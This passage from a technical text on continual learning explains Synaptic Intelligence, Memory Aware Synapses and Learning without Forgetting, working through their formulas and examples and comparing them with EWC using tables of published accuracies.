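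$$L(\theta(t_0)) - L(\theta(t_1)) = \sum_k \omega_k \qquad\qquad \omega_k = -\int_{t_0}^{t_1} g_k(\theta(t))\, \theta_k'(t)\, dt$$

The minus sign makes $\omega_k$ positive for a weight whose movement reduced the loss. The sum of $\omega_k$ over all weights depends only on where training started and ended, but each weight's share depends on the path between those points.

In practice, SI replaces the integral with a running sum. After every training step, it updates

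$$\omega_k \leftarrow \omega_k - g_k\, \Delta\theta_k$$

where $\Delta\theta_k$ is the change the step made to the weight. Training already produces both factors, so the extra computation is tiny. Under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the change is $-\eta g_k$, and each step adds $\eta g_k^2$. Zenke and Laborieux (2024), in *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning*, point out that a synapse could therefore estimate its importance by adding up the squares of its own changes. They find it hard to see how a real synapse could compute the Fisher information.

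### From contribution to penalty

At the end of each task, SI converts $\omega_k$ into an importance $\Omega_k$ and resets $\omega_k$ to zero. During task $\mu$, the network minimizes

$$L(\theta) = L_\mu(\theta) + c \sum_k \Omega_k\, (\theta_k - \tilde\theta_k)^2 \qquad\qquad \Omega_k = \sum_{\nu < \mu} \frac{\omega_k^\nu}{(\Delta_k^\nu)^2 + \xi}$$

Here $\tilde\theta_k$ is the weight's value at the end of the previous task, $\Delta_k^\nu$ is the distance it moved during task $\nu$, $\xi$ is a small damping constant, and $c$ is the penalty strength.

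Zenke and colleagues divide by the squared displacement so that the penalty is a parabola that has its lowest point at the old weights and rises by $\omega_k$ when the weight returns to where it started. A parabola that rises by $\omega$ over a distance $\Delta$ has the coefficient $\omega / \Delta^2$. The division also gives the penalty the same units as the loss.

For a single weight with a quadratic loss, the penalty can match the old loss exactly. Let the old loss be $\frac{h}{2}(\theta - \theta_A)^2$, with training starting at a distance $d$ from the optimum. The loss falls from $hd^2/2$ to zero, so $\omega = hd^2/2$. The weight moved by $d$, so without damping $\Omega = h/2$. At $c = 1$, the penalty is then $\frac{h}{2}(\theta - \theta_A)^2$.

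The original paper is inconsistent about the factor of one half. Its general formula for quadratic losses gives $hd^2/2$, but its formula for weights that do not interact gives $hd^2$. The normalized importance equals half the curvature, not the full curvature as Zenke and colleagues conclude. Half is the right value because SI's penalty, unlike EWC's, has no factor of one half in front. In the earlier two-weight example, with Fisher values of 10 and 0.1, SI's importances would be 5 and 0.05, so SI at $c = 1$ would reach the same final weights as EWC at $\lambda = 1$.

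Damping is necessary because a weight that hardly moves has a numerator and a denominator near zero, and noise can make their ratio enormous. But damping also lowers the importance of weights that moved only a little. In the one-weight case, the importance becomes

$$\Omega = \frac{h}{2} \cdot \frac{d^2}{d^2 + \xi}$$

With $\xi = 0.1$, a weight that starts 0.1 from its optimum receives only 9% of the importance it should have. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, found that on permuted MNIST almost every denominator was close to the damping term $\xi$, so dividing by the displacement had practically no effect.

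In theory, $c = 1$ gives old and new tasks equal weight. Zenke and colleagues expected to need a lower value because noisy gradients inflate $\omega$. Finite steps also inflate it slightly. In the one-weight case with step size $\eta$, the running sum is $hd^2/(2 - \eta h)$, which is about 5% too high when $\eta h = 0.1$. The best value varies widely between experiments. Zenke and colleagues used 1 on split MNIST and 0.1 on permuted MNIST, and Benzing's best value on a sequence of CIFAR tasks was 5 when he re-initialized the weights before each task and 0.5 when he did not.

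### Interacting weights and longer sequences

When weights interact, SI and the diagonal Fisher values make different errors. In the earlier example, task A depends only on the sum of two weights, $L_A = 5(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 2)^2$. If training moves both weights from 0 to 1, the loss falls from 20 to 0, each weight receives half the credit, and each $\Omega$ is 10. If both weights later move up to 3, SI's penalty is 80, which equals the true rise in task A's loss, while the diagonal Fisher estimate was 40. But SI penalizes movement in the harmless direction, in which one weight rises and the other falls, even more than EWC does. With task B's optimum at $(3, -1)$, training under SI lowers task B's loss only from 4 to 3.63, compared with 3.31 for EWC.

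The normalization can also hide differences between weights. Suppose task A has the loss $L_A = 5(\theta_1 + 0.1\,\theta_2 - 1.1)^2$. The curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. Under gradient descent, the second weight moves a tenth as far and receives a hundredth of the credit. After division by the squared displacement, both weights have the same importance, 5.05. Zenke and colleagues argue that in such cases the normalized importances recover the curvature of each weight, but this holds only if every weight has the same denominator. Damping restores part of the difference. If the first weight moves by 1 and $\xi = 0.1$, the importances are 4.59 and 0.46.

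Zenke and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation covers only two tasks. In the earlier one-weight example, where three tasks have minima at 1, 3 and 5, SI goes wrong on the third. After task A, $\Omega = 0.5$, and with $c = 1$ task B ends at 2, halfway between its own minimum and the old one. Task B's loss has fallen from 2 to 0.5 over a distance of 1, so SI adds 1.5, three times the correct 0.5. The total importance is 2 instead of 1, and task C ends at 2.6, while joint training would end at 3. This happens because the penalty stopped the weight partway down task B's slope, where the loss was still falling steeply. A smaller $c$ can correct the error for one weight, but the error differs between weights, so no single $c$ corrects it for all.

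Park, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Learning by Asymmetric Loss Approximation with Single-Side Overestimation*, corrected the formula by subtracting the old penalty that the weight had already incurred. In the example, this gives $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$, and task C ends at 3. They also noted that SI measures the loss only on the side from which the weight arrived. When they moved individual weights away from a trained solution, the loss often rose much more steeply on one side than on the other, so a symmetric parabola can badly underestimate the increase. Their method multiplies the importance on the unseen side by a constant.

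After 30 permuted MNIST tasks, average accuracy was 94.4% with their method, 75.2% with SI and 73.8% with EWC. The asymmetry accounts for little of that gap, because the method still reached 92% when they made the penalty symmetric by setting the constant to 1. Over 100 tasks the asymmetry mattered more, raising accuracy from 62% to 79%.

### The 2017 experiments

Zenke and colleagues first tested SI on split MNIST, with separate output units for each pair of digits, and repeated the experiment ten times. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units and trained for 10 passes through each task's data. Without the penalty, by the end of the sequence its accuracy on the first two pairs fell to about 50%, which is chance. With $c = 1$, accuracy on those pairs fell only slightly.

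The permuted MNIST test used ten shuffles and a larger network, with two hidden layers of 2,000 units. With $c = 0.1$, SI kept high accuracy on all ten tasks and finished slightly below joint training. The results were close to EWC's, although Zenke and colleagues copied the EWC curve from the original EWC paper instead of running EWC on their own network. Benzing later ran both methods on the same architecture, tuned the regularization strength separately for each, and found almost the same accuracy, 97.2% for SI and 97.1% for EWC.

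In the third test, a convolutional network learned all ten classes of CIFAR-10, then five groups of ten classes from its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, with 60 passes through the data for each task. Without the penalty, accuracy was lower on older tasks. With the penalty, accuracy was similar across tasks and higher than without it on every task except the last.

The penalty also seemed to help the network generalize on new tasks. On the CIFAR-100 groups, its validation accuracy matched or exceeded that of a network trained from scratch on each group alone, although its training accuracy was lower. In a separate test that split CIFAR-10 into two halves, SI improved accuracy on the second half by about 4.5% compared with plain fine-tuning. Zenke and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting. The CIFAR-100 groups have only a tenth as many examples per class as CIFAR-10, and a penalty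 that keeps the network close to useful earlier features limits how much it can overfit a small dataset. Such gains are less likely when the new task has plenty of data or needs quite different features.

### What SI measures when gradients are noisy

In the path integral, $g_k$ is the slope of the loss over the whole dataset. Training estimates this slope from a small batch at each step, which gives $g + \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is random noise. SI uses the same batch to choose the step and to measure its effect. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 1, it therefore records $(g + \sigma)^2$, which averages $g^2 + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$, whereas the true contribution averages $g^2$.

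Suppose a weight's true slope is 1 and the noise is +3 or −3 with equal probability. The batch slope is then 4 or −2, and its square is 16 or 4, so SI records 10 on average when the true value is 1. A weight with a true slope of zero would still get 9, even though its movements do not reduce the loss.

Zenke and colleagues knew that noise inflated $\omega$, so they lowered $c$ to compensate. Benzing showed that this noise makes up most of $\omega$. He computed an unbiased version by choosing the step with one batch and measuring the gradient with a second, independent batch. On permuted MNIST, the bias was five to six times as large as the unbiased part. He then tested each part separately, along with a bias-only version that multiplies each step by pure noise and so contains none of the path integral.

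| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST | CIFAR-10/100 |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, bias only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| SI, unbiased | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Second-Order Synapses | 97.3% | 74.1% |
| SI, batches of 2,048 | 96.2% | 70.0% |
| Second-Order Synapses, batches of 2,048 | 97.1% | 74.4% |

The bias works as an importance measure because of how Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, scales its steps. Adam keeps a running average $v$ of each weight's squared batch gradients and divides the weight's step by $\sqrt{v}$, so each term in SI's sum is roughly a squared gradient divided by $\sqrt{v}$. Over training, the squared gradients average to about $v$, so the sum is roughly proportional to $v/\sqrt{v} = \sqrt{v}$. Since $v$ roughly estimates the diagonal Fisher information, SI with Adam approximates the square root of the diagonal Fisher information. On permuted MNIST, the correlation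 between SI's importances and $\sqrt{v}$ was almost 1.

Benzing concludes that the bias, not the path integral, explains SI's performance. This is fair for the standard algorithm, but the unbiased version also works well. It scored 96.3% on permuted MNIST, while the better of two baselines that penalize all weights equally reached 88% in his tests. The path integral therefore identifies important weights, though less well than the noise does.

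If SI depends on noise, larger batches should harm it, because averaging over more examples reduces the noise. Benzing confirmed this by increasing the batch size from 256 images to 2,048, which lowered SI's performance by 1 point on permuted MNIST and more than 4 on CIFAR. The performance of his alternative, Second-Order Synapses, which estimates the second moment of the gradients directly, hardly changed. He also expects SI to undervalue small or easy datasets, because training on them takes fewer steps or the gradients shrink quickly, but he did not test this.

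On later tasks, the penalty can also make $\omega$ negative by pushing a weight in a direction that increases the current task's loss. Benzing had to set negative values to zero to reproduce the published results. The original paper does not mention this step, though its code does something similar. *Do Artificial Neural Networks Need Dendritic Nanotubes?* (2026), for example, still uses the clipped formula.

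### Memory Aware Synapses

The third common way to score weights uses the network's output instead of its loss. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, measured how strongly the output $F(x;\theta)$ responds to a small change in each weight, averaged over $N$ inputs:

$$\Omega_k = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial\, \lVert F(x_n; \theta) \rVert^2}{\partial \theta_k} \right|$$

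The penalty has the same form as SI's. Taking the squared length of the output vector reduces it to one number, so each input needs one backward pass instead of one per output unit. In two experiments, Aljundi and colleagues found no significant difference in forgetting between this shortcut and the full calculation.

They argued that outputs are a better source of information than the loss, whose gradients are close to zero once training has converged. The same weakness makes EWC neglect confident examples, and *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) demonstrates it in the final layer's weights. Whether MAS avoids it depends on which output it uses. If $F$ is the list of predicted probabilities, the gradient also shrinks as the network becomes confident. The MAS code uses the logits, the raw scores before the network converts them to probabilities, which do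 not have that problem. However, adding the same constant to every logit changes the importances without changing any prediction. Benzing found that the two versions performed equally well.

MAS can compute importance on any inputs, including unlabelled ones encountered after training. Aljundi and colleagues used this to protect only what a user needs. After a network had learned to classify flowers, they computed importance on images of a single species and then trained the network on seven more datasets. Its accuracy dropped by 2% on that species, compared with 8% on flowers as a whole. Because fewer weights were protected, the network reached 84% on the last dataset instead of 69%.

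With every task fully protected, MAS averaged 52.7% over the eight datasets and SI 50.5%, compared with 32.7% for plain fine-tuning. But the protection limited new learning. On the last dataset, photographs of house numbers, fine-tuning reached 90.3%, compared with 69.1% for MAS and 66.1% for SI.

### How similar the importances are

Benzing's analysis also links MAS to the Fisher information. For a confident classifier, the MAS importance is roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient of the log-likelihood, while the Fisher value is the average squared gradient. If a weight's gradients are normally distributed around zero, the first average is about 0.8 times the square root of the second. MAS, like SI, therefore approximates the square root of the Fisher information. He measured correlations between MAS and that square root of about 0.9 on permuted MNIST and close to 1 on CIFAR.

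Taking the square root compresses the differences between weights, so a weight with 100 times the Fisher value of another has only 10 times the importance under SI or MAS. Benzing knows of no theoretical reason to prefer the square root, and it made little difference in his experiments. The Fisher values and their square roots both scored 97.1% on permuted MNIST. On CIFAR, the Fisher values scored 73.1% and their square roots 73.5%.

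Kutalev (2022), in *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights*, compared the measures layer by layer in a small network that learned ten permuted MNIST tasks. MAS had correlations above 0.8 with both SI and the Fisher values, and SI had correlations above 0.75 with the Fisher values. Squaring the MAS importances brought them closer to the Fisher values, as Benzing's analysis predicts. Ehret, Henning and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks*, similarly found that both the SI importances and the Fisher values rose with sequence length in networks that had to memorize and repeat random sequences.

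Similar weight scores may not be why the three methods perform alike. Kutalev also tested a fourth measure, based on the total signal that passes through each weight. Its scores correlated with the others at about 0.6 near the input and negatively at the output layer, yet he reports that it protects old tasks about as well. The most likely explanation is that permuted MNIST is too easy a test to separate good importance measures from mediocre ones.

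### Labels, extra passes and memory

The practical differences between the methods are clearer than the differences in accuracy.

| | EWC | SI | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels needed to score weights | None, or the dataset's for the empirical Fisher | Whatever the training loss uses | None |
| Separate pass through data after each task | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can score a network that is already trained | Yes | No | Yes |
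| Extra numbers per weight between tasks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Extra numbers per weight during training | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Aljundi and colleagues argue that their method has an advantage over both EWC and SI because it works without labels, and *Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of the three methods on brain recordings, repeats this claim. The claim is true of SI and of EWC with the empirical Fisher, but not of EWC with the exact Fisher, which needs only inputs.

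The separate pass often takes little compute. Benzing used 1,000 images per task for EWC and MAS on permuted MNIST and 500 on CIFAR. MAS needs only one backward pass per input regardless of the number of network outputs, while the compute needed for the exact Fisher grows with that number.

The memory counts assume that EWC uses a single merged penalty. SI's third number during training is the running sum $\omega$.

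SI's most serious practical limitation is that it must track training from the start. A downloaded network comes with its final weights but not the path that led to them, so SI cannot score how important those weights were to what the network learned before. Aljundi and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and left ImageNet out of their task sequence because SI would have required them to retrain that network from scratch. Even on later tasks, SI can undervalue a pretrained weight that was already useful and barely moved, because the damping term shrinks its importance.

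## Learning without Forgetting: holding the outputs instead of the weights

Unlike EWC, SI and MAS, which restrict the weights, Learning without Forgetting (LwF) restricts the network's outputs. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers whose original training data are no longer available. LwF therefore uses the new task's images to preserve the old outputs. For example, when a network that recognizes scenes learns bird species, it is trained to keep giving each bird photo the same scene probabilities as before.

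### The procedure

Li and Hoiem divide the network's weights into three groups. The shared weights $\theta_s$ make up nearly all of the network. In AlexNet, the eight-layer image classifier they used most, these are the first seven layers. The old output layer $\theta_o$ turns the shared features into scores for the old classes, and the new output layer $\theta_n$ does the same for the new classes. Training then has four steps:

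1. Run every image of the new task through the old network and record the probabilities it gives to the old classes.
2. Add the new output layer, with random weights.
3. Freeze $\theta_s$ and $\theta_o$, and train only $\theta_n$ until it converges (the warm-up).
4. Unfreeze everything and train all three groups together.

In the last step the network minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{old}} + R$$

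$L_{\text{new}}$ is the cross-entropy on the new labels, and $R$ is weight decay. $L_{\text{old}}$ compares the network's current probabilities for the old classes with the recorded ones. The penalty strength $\lambda_o$ was 1 in most of the experiments. Each image passes through the shared layers once for both losses, so training is only slightly slower than plain fine-tuning.

The warm-up stops a random output layer from disturbing the shared weights before the layer has learned anything. It helps plain fine-tuning more than it helps LwF. Li and Hoiem trained a network with about 57% accuracy on ImageNet to classify bird species. After fine-tuning, its ImageNet accuracy was 50.9% with the warm-up and 42.5% without it. After LwF, it was 54.7% with the warm-up and 53.5% without it. They used the warm-up for fine-tuning in their main experiments, which makes fine-tuning a stronger baseline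 than usual.

### Distillation and temperature

$L_{\text{old}}$ is a distillation loss. Distillation trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, which in LwF is an earlier version of the same network. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed the technique to compress a large model into a small one. They argued that the probabilities a classifier gives to wrong answers hold much of what it has learned. For example, it may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller probability of being a carrot.

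These probabilities can be as low as one in a million, too low to have much effect on the cross-entropy. Hinton and colleagues therefore soften them with a temperature $\tau$, which divides each raw score (logit) $z_i$ before the network converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_i' = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

The two forms are equal because $p_i$ is proportional to $e^{z_i}$. LwF softens both the recorded and the current probabilities, and then takes their cross-entropy:

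$$L_{\text{old}} = -\sum_i p_i' \log q_i'$$

where $p'$ comes from the old network and $q'$ from the current one.

Suppose the old network gave one image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two old classes. At a temperature of 2, the formula takes their square roots, 0.949 and 0.316, and divides each by their sum, 1.265, to give targets of 0.75 and 0.25. The smaller probability now has more weight in the loss, so training does more to preserve it. The effect is much larger for more confident predictions, where a probability of one in a million becomes about one in a thousand.

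The gradient of this loss with respect to the current logit $i$ is $(q_i' - p_i')/\tau$. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, as they do after the warm-up, because $\theta_s$ and $\theta_o$ have not changed yet. The distillation loss therefore has no effect until the new task has moved the shared weights. Hinton and colleagues note that the gradients shrink roughly as $1/\tau^2$, so they multiply the loss by $\tau^2$. Li and Hoiem's formula lacks this factor, so raising the temperature would also weaken the protection of the old tasks unless $\lambda_o$ rose with it.

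Li and Hoiem chose a temperature of 2 by a grid search. They tried replacing the distillation loss with absolute error, squared error and ordinary cross-entropy, and distillation performed only slightly better. They concluded that keeping the old outputs similar is important, but that the exact measure of similarity is not.

### Limits on weights and limits on behaviour

Very different weights can give a network the same outputs. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, trained a small image classifier from three random starting points. The three sets of weights began far apart and moved further apart, yet all three networks fitted the training data perfectly and reached about 50% accuracy on new images. Their outputs were almost the same at the start and changed in nearly the same way early in training. The distance the weights moved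 between one pass through the data and the next was also a poor guide to how much the outputs changed, and the two were negatively correlated for most of training.

A weight penalty keeps the network near one solution to the old task. In *Encoder Based Lifelong Learning*, Rannen Triki, Aljundi and colleagues (2017) criticized EWC for this, since a different solution might suit both tasks better. An output penalty allows any solution that gives the same outputs.

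In the earlier two-weight example, task A depended only on the sum of the weights, $L_A = 5(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 2)^2$, and task B's optimum was at $(3, -1)$, where the sum is still 2. EWC and SI both stopped close to the starting point $(1, 1)$. Now suppose task A's network has output $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, its inputs are all $(1, 1)$, and we penalize changes in its output, rather than in its weights, by $5(\text{new output} - \text{old output})^2$. If task B's inputs are also $(1, 1)$, the penalty is zero wherever the weights sum to 2, so the network can move all the way to $(3, -1)$ and solve both tasks.

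But if task B's inputs are all $(1, 0)$, the old output on them is $\theta_1$, so the penalty holds the first weight near 1 and lets the second go to −1. The weights end at $(1.18, -1)$, and task A's loss rises from 0 to 16.5. Plain fine-tuning would have reached $(3, -1)$ and kept task A's loss at 0, so here an output penalty on the wrong inputs is worse than no penalty.

The link to EWC is closer than it looks. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, and at a temperature of 1, the distillation loss rises above its minimum by about

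$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top F_B\, \delta$$

Here $F_B$ is the Fisher information matrix for the old task's outputs, averaged over the new task's inputs. EWC uses the same quadratic form, but keeps only the diagonal of the matrix and averages over the old task's inputs. LwF therefore accounts for all the interactions between weights without computing a matrix. It also keeps working for larger weight changes, because it measures the outputs directly. Its weakness is that it measures them on the new task's inputs rather than the old task's.

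Li and Hoiem compared LwF with a penalty on the squared distance of the shared weights from their old values, tested at a range of strengths. The penalty performed worse than LwF, with results between those of frozen weights and free fine-tuning. Li and Hoiem suggest that many small weight changes can add up to a big change in the outputs. Unlike EWC, the penalty treated all weights equally, so the test does not show that LwF beats EWC.

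Benjamin and colleagues compared an output penalty with EWC on a sequence of eight permuted MNIST tasks. Their penalty used 1,024 stored images from the old tasks, which avoids LwF's problem with inputs but breaks LwF's rule against keeping old data. It preserved the first task better than EWC, though not better than SI. They tuned their own penalty strength but copied those of EWC and SI from the original papers. The right $\lambda$ for EWC can differ a hundredfold between implementations, so the comparison with EWC is weak evidence. Their finding that holding the outputs on the stored images worked better than retraining on the same images is firmer.

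### The original experiments

Li and Hoiem started from networks trained on either ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 object classes, or Places365, which has about 1.6 million photographs in 365 kinds of scene. The new tasks VOC (everyday objects), Scenes (indoor scenes) and CUB (bird species) had only 5,000 to 6,000 training images each. Li and Hoiem also added MNIST, where they expected LwF to struggle.

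Besides fine-tuning and joint training, Learning without Forgetting tests feature extraction, which freezes the old network and trains a small new classifier on its features. Feature extraction doesn't change the old task's score, so its first number below is also the old network's score before training on the new task. Each cell gives the old task's score and then the new task's, in percent, averaged over three runs with AlexNet. Scores are accuracies, except on VOC, where they are mean average precision.

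| Old task → new task | Feature extraction | Plain fine-tuning | LwF | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → VOC | 57.0 / 75.6 | 55.3 / 75.8 | 56.2 / 76.1 | 56.9 / 75.9 |
| ImageNet → Scenes | 57.1 / 61.2 | 53.9 / 63.7 | 55.9 / 64.5 | 56.4 / 63.9 |
| ImageNet → CUB | 57.0 / 52.5 | 50.9 / 57.0 | 54.7 / 57.7 | 55.3 / 56.6 |
| Places365 → VOC | 51.7 / 68.8 | 48.4 / 70.3 | 50.6 / 70.2 | 51.3 / 70.2 |
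| Places365 → Scenes | 51.7 / 73.5 | 48.8 / 73.5 | 50.9 / 75.2 | 51.2 / 74.9 |
| Places365 → CUB | 51.7 / 22.5 | 43.3 / 35.8 | 47.9 / 34.8 | 50.2 / 36.3 |
| ImageNet → MNIST | 57.1 / 98.5 | 47.0 / 99.3 | 49.8 / 99.3 | 57.0 / 99.3 |

In the six pairs that use only photographs, LwF lost between 0.8 and 3.8 points on the old task, while fine-tuning lost between 1.7 and 8.4. LwF prevented between half and three-quarters of the forgetting and came close to joint training without using any old data. It also scored higher than fine-tuning on four of the seven new tasks, which surprised Li and Hoiem. They think the distillation loss reduces overfitting by acting as a regularizer. Most of these gains were below one point, though, so the safer conclusion is that LwF learned the new tasks about as well as fine-tuning did.

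LwF did worst when the new images were least like the old ones. After training on bird species, the Places365 network lost 3.8 points, compared with 1.5 for joint training. After training on handwritten digits, the ImageNet network lost 7.3 points, while joint training lost almost nothing. One set of weights could therefore handle both photographs and digits, but the digit images held too little information about how the network classified photographs for LwF to find those weights.

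The gap also widened in the larger 16-layer VGG network, where LwF lost 8.2 points on ImageNet after training on bird species, compared with 18.1 for fine-tuning and 0.2 for joint training. Li and Hoiem also split VOC and Scenes into three parts each, and LwF fell behind joint training on the old task as they added the parts one at a time.

### New images as a poor sample of the old task

The main objection to LwF is that the new images may not represent the old task's images well, as Li and Hoiem acknowledged. Rannen Triki and colleagues described LwF as making two substitutions in joint training, which would minimize the old task's loss on old images and their labels. LwF replaces the labels with the old network's outputs, which is reasonable if that network was accurate. It also replaces the old images with new ones. The information lost in this second substitution depends on how far apart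 the two distributions are, and is not guaranteed to be small.

van de Ven and colleagues describe the new images as one choice of "anchor points", the inputs at which a method holds the network's outputs fixed. In 1995 Anthony Robins showed that even random patterns can serve as anchor points for simple problems, an approach he called pseudorehearsal. Harder problems need anchor points that represent the old inputs well. Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*, give the usual argument for LwF's choice: natural images occupy only a small part of the space of possible images, so photographs from a new task cover some of the same ground as photographs from an old one.

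Hinton and colleagues distilled a large digit classifier into a smaller one, leaving every 3 out of the smaller network's training images. The small network misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias for class 3 was much too low. After they raised the bias to the value that worked best on the test set, the network classified 98.6% of the threes correctly, although it had never seen one in training. When the training images included only 7s and 8s, its error rate on the test set was 47.3%, or 13.2% after a similar correction. The large network's outputs on one set of images can therefore carry a good deal of information about others, at least when all of them are handwritten digits.

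*Expert Gate* (2016) keeps a separate network for each task and starts each new one from the network for the most closely related old task. It uses LwF only if a measure of relatedness between the two tasks is above 0.85. Otherwise it uses plain fine-tuning, because training the network to preserve its old outputs on unrelated images may hurt performance.

Rannen Triki and colleagues instead added a second constraint to LwF. After each task they trained a small autoencoder, a network that compresses the features the task depends on into a short code, and then penalized changes in that code during later tasks. After training on ImageNet, then Scenes, then birds, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.0% to 37.5% with fine-tuning, 53.3% with LwF and 54.9% with their addition. The improvement over LwF is modest, perhaps because the method still computes the codes on the new task's images. Deep Model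 Consolidation trains a separate network on the new task and then distills the old and new networks into one, using unlabelled images from other sources.

The choice of inputs matters even more in diffusion models, which a later section covers.

### The 2021 defence

For several years researchers mostly used LwF as a weak baseline and believed that it broke down on long sequences of tasks. Oren and Wolf (2021), in *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning*, blamed the networks used in earlier tests. They divided CIFAR-100 into 10 or 20 tasks and Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes, into 40. Each task had its own output layer, as is usual in task-incremental learning. They kept the temperature at 2 and the penalty strength at 1, and dropped the warm-up and the weight decay. The table gives LwF's average final accuracy, with the forgetting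 score in brackets.

| Network | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet-like, with dropout | 28.1 (52.9) | 31.3 (54.4) | 25.0 (50.5) |
| AlexNet-like, no dropout | 67.0 (2.9) | 75.5 (3.1) | 66.9 (2.8) |
| Wide ResNet | 71.2 (2.9) | 79.4 (3.7) | 72.6 (4.5) |
| Wide ResNet, augmented images | 83.7 (0.6) | 86.6 (1.5) | 78.6 (2.1) |
| Joint training, same set-up | 89.9 | 93.2 | 86.7 |

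Dropout caused most of the forgetting, and removing it cut forgetting from about 50 points to about 3. Oren and Wolf explain that dropout switches off a random set of units at each step, so the distillation loss constrains a random set of weights regardless of their importance to the old tasks. A Wide ResNet, a modern network with many channels in each layer, raised accuracy further, but extra depth did not help. Random flips, shifts and colour changes to the training images then improved accuracy and reduced forgetting. Oren and Wolf had expected this because the altered images are more varied, which narrows the gap between the inputs of different tasks.

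In this form LwF finished ahead of EWC and the other methods Oren and Wolf tested, though the next section looks at such comparisons more closely. The results show that LwF can handle 40 tasks in a row, but they do not answer the objection about inputs. All the tasks in each sequence were random groups of classes from a single dataset, so every new task's images looked much like the old ones. Oren and Wolf accept that the distillation loss stops constraining the network when the inputs are very dissimilar, but they did not test such a case.

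### One output layer for all classes

LwF in its original form needs to know which output layer to use, so it suits only task-incremental learning. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, adapted it to class-incremental learning. Their version, LwF.MC (for multi-class), has a single output layer that gains a unit for each new class. Each unit gives a separate probability $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 that the image belongs to class $c$, and these probabilities need not add up to 1. For an image $x$ the loss is

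$$L = -\sum_{c} \left[\, t_c \log g_c(x) + (1 - t_c) \log\left(1 - g_c(x)\right) \right]$$

For a new class, the target $t_c$ is 1 if the image belongs to it and 0 otherwise. For an old class, $t_c$ is the probability the old network gave it, so the same formula serves as both the classification loss and the distillation loss.

This version performs much worse when the classes arrive in small groups. Rebuffi and colleagues compared it on CIFAR-100 with two methods that stored 2,000 old images. One was ordinary replay, without distillation. The other was their own method, iCaRL, which added distillation and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average features. The figures are accuracies over all classes seen so far, averaged over the steps of the sequence.

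| Classes per step | LwF.MC | Stored images, no distillation | iCaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.7% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 56.7% | 61.2% |
| 10 | 44.4% | 58.1% | 64.1% |
| 20 | 54.4% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| 50 | 64.5% | 61.5% | 68.6% |

Distillation alone beat stored images alone with two steps of 50 classes, but it was almost useless with 50 steps of two classes. One likely reason is that each network learns from the outputs of the previous one, so it copies that network's errors and adds its own.

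LwF.MC also chose recently learned classes too often, and plain fine-tuning assigned every test image to a class from the last group. This bias arises because the network sees no images of the old classes while it learns a new one, so nothing teaches the new unit to give a low probability to an old image. In task-incremental learning this does no harm, because the new units never compete with the old ones. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey that tested thirteen methods, found that methods that explicitly correct the bias towards recent classes perform better.

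Dhar, Singh and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Learning without Memorizing* that a network can keep the same output for an old class while basing it on a different part of the image. They therefore penalized changes in the network's attention map, which marks the pixels that most influence its score for a class. This consistently improved on LwF.MC for CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet, still without using old images.

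More recent methods that store no images often keep a prototype for each old class, the average of its feature vectors. Training on new classes changes the features, so the stored averages go out of date, and the network cannot recompute them exactly without the old images. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) addresses this problem.

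## How well the three methods protect classifiers

By 2019 the published results for EWC contradicted each other. Kirkpatrick et al. and Zenke et al. had reported that it protected old tasks well. In *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), Kemker, McClure et al. tested it on bird species and sound clips as well as digits, and concluded that no existing method had solved catastrophic forgetting. Van de Ven and Tolias traced much of the disagreement to the test setting. They ran EWC, online EWC, SI and LwF on the same network in three settings. In the task-incremental setting, the network receives the task label. In the domain-incremental setting, it doesn't, but every task uses the same set of answers. In the class-incremental setting, it must choose among all the classes so far.

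### The same tests in three settings

Each network had two hidden layers, with 400 units each for split MNIST and 1,000 for permuted MNIST. The table shows the percent accuracy at the end of the sequence, averaged over all tasks and 20 runs. For the replay rows, a simple image generator (a variational autoencoder) learned the same sequence of tasks and produced imitations of the old digits.

| Method | Split MNIST, task | Split, domain | Split, class | Permuted MNIST, task | Permuted, domain | Permuted, class |
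|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 17.3 |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 | 94.7 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Online EWC | 99.1 | 64.3 | 20.0 | 96.0 | 94.4 | 33.9 |
| SI | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 | 94.8 | 95.3 | 29.3 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 | 69.8 | 72.6 | 22.6 |
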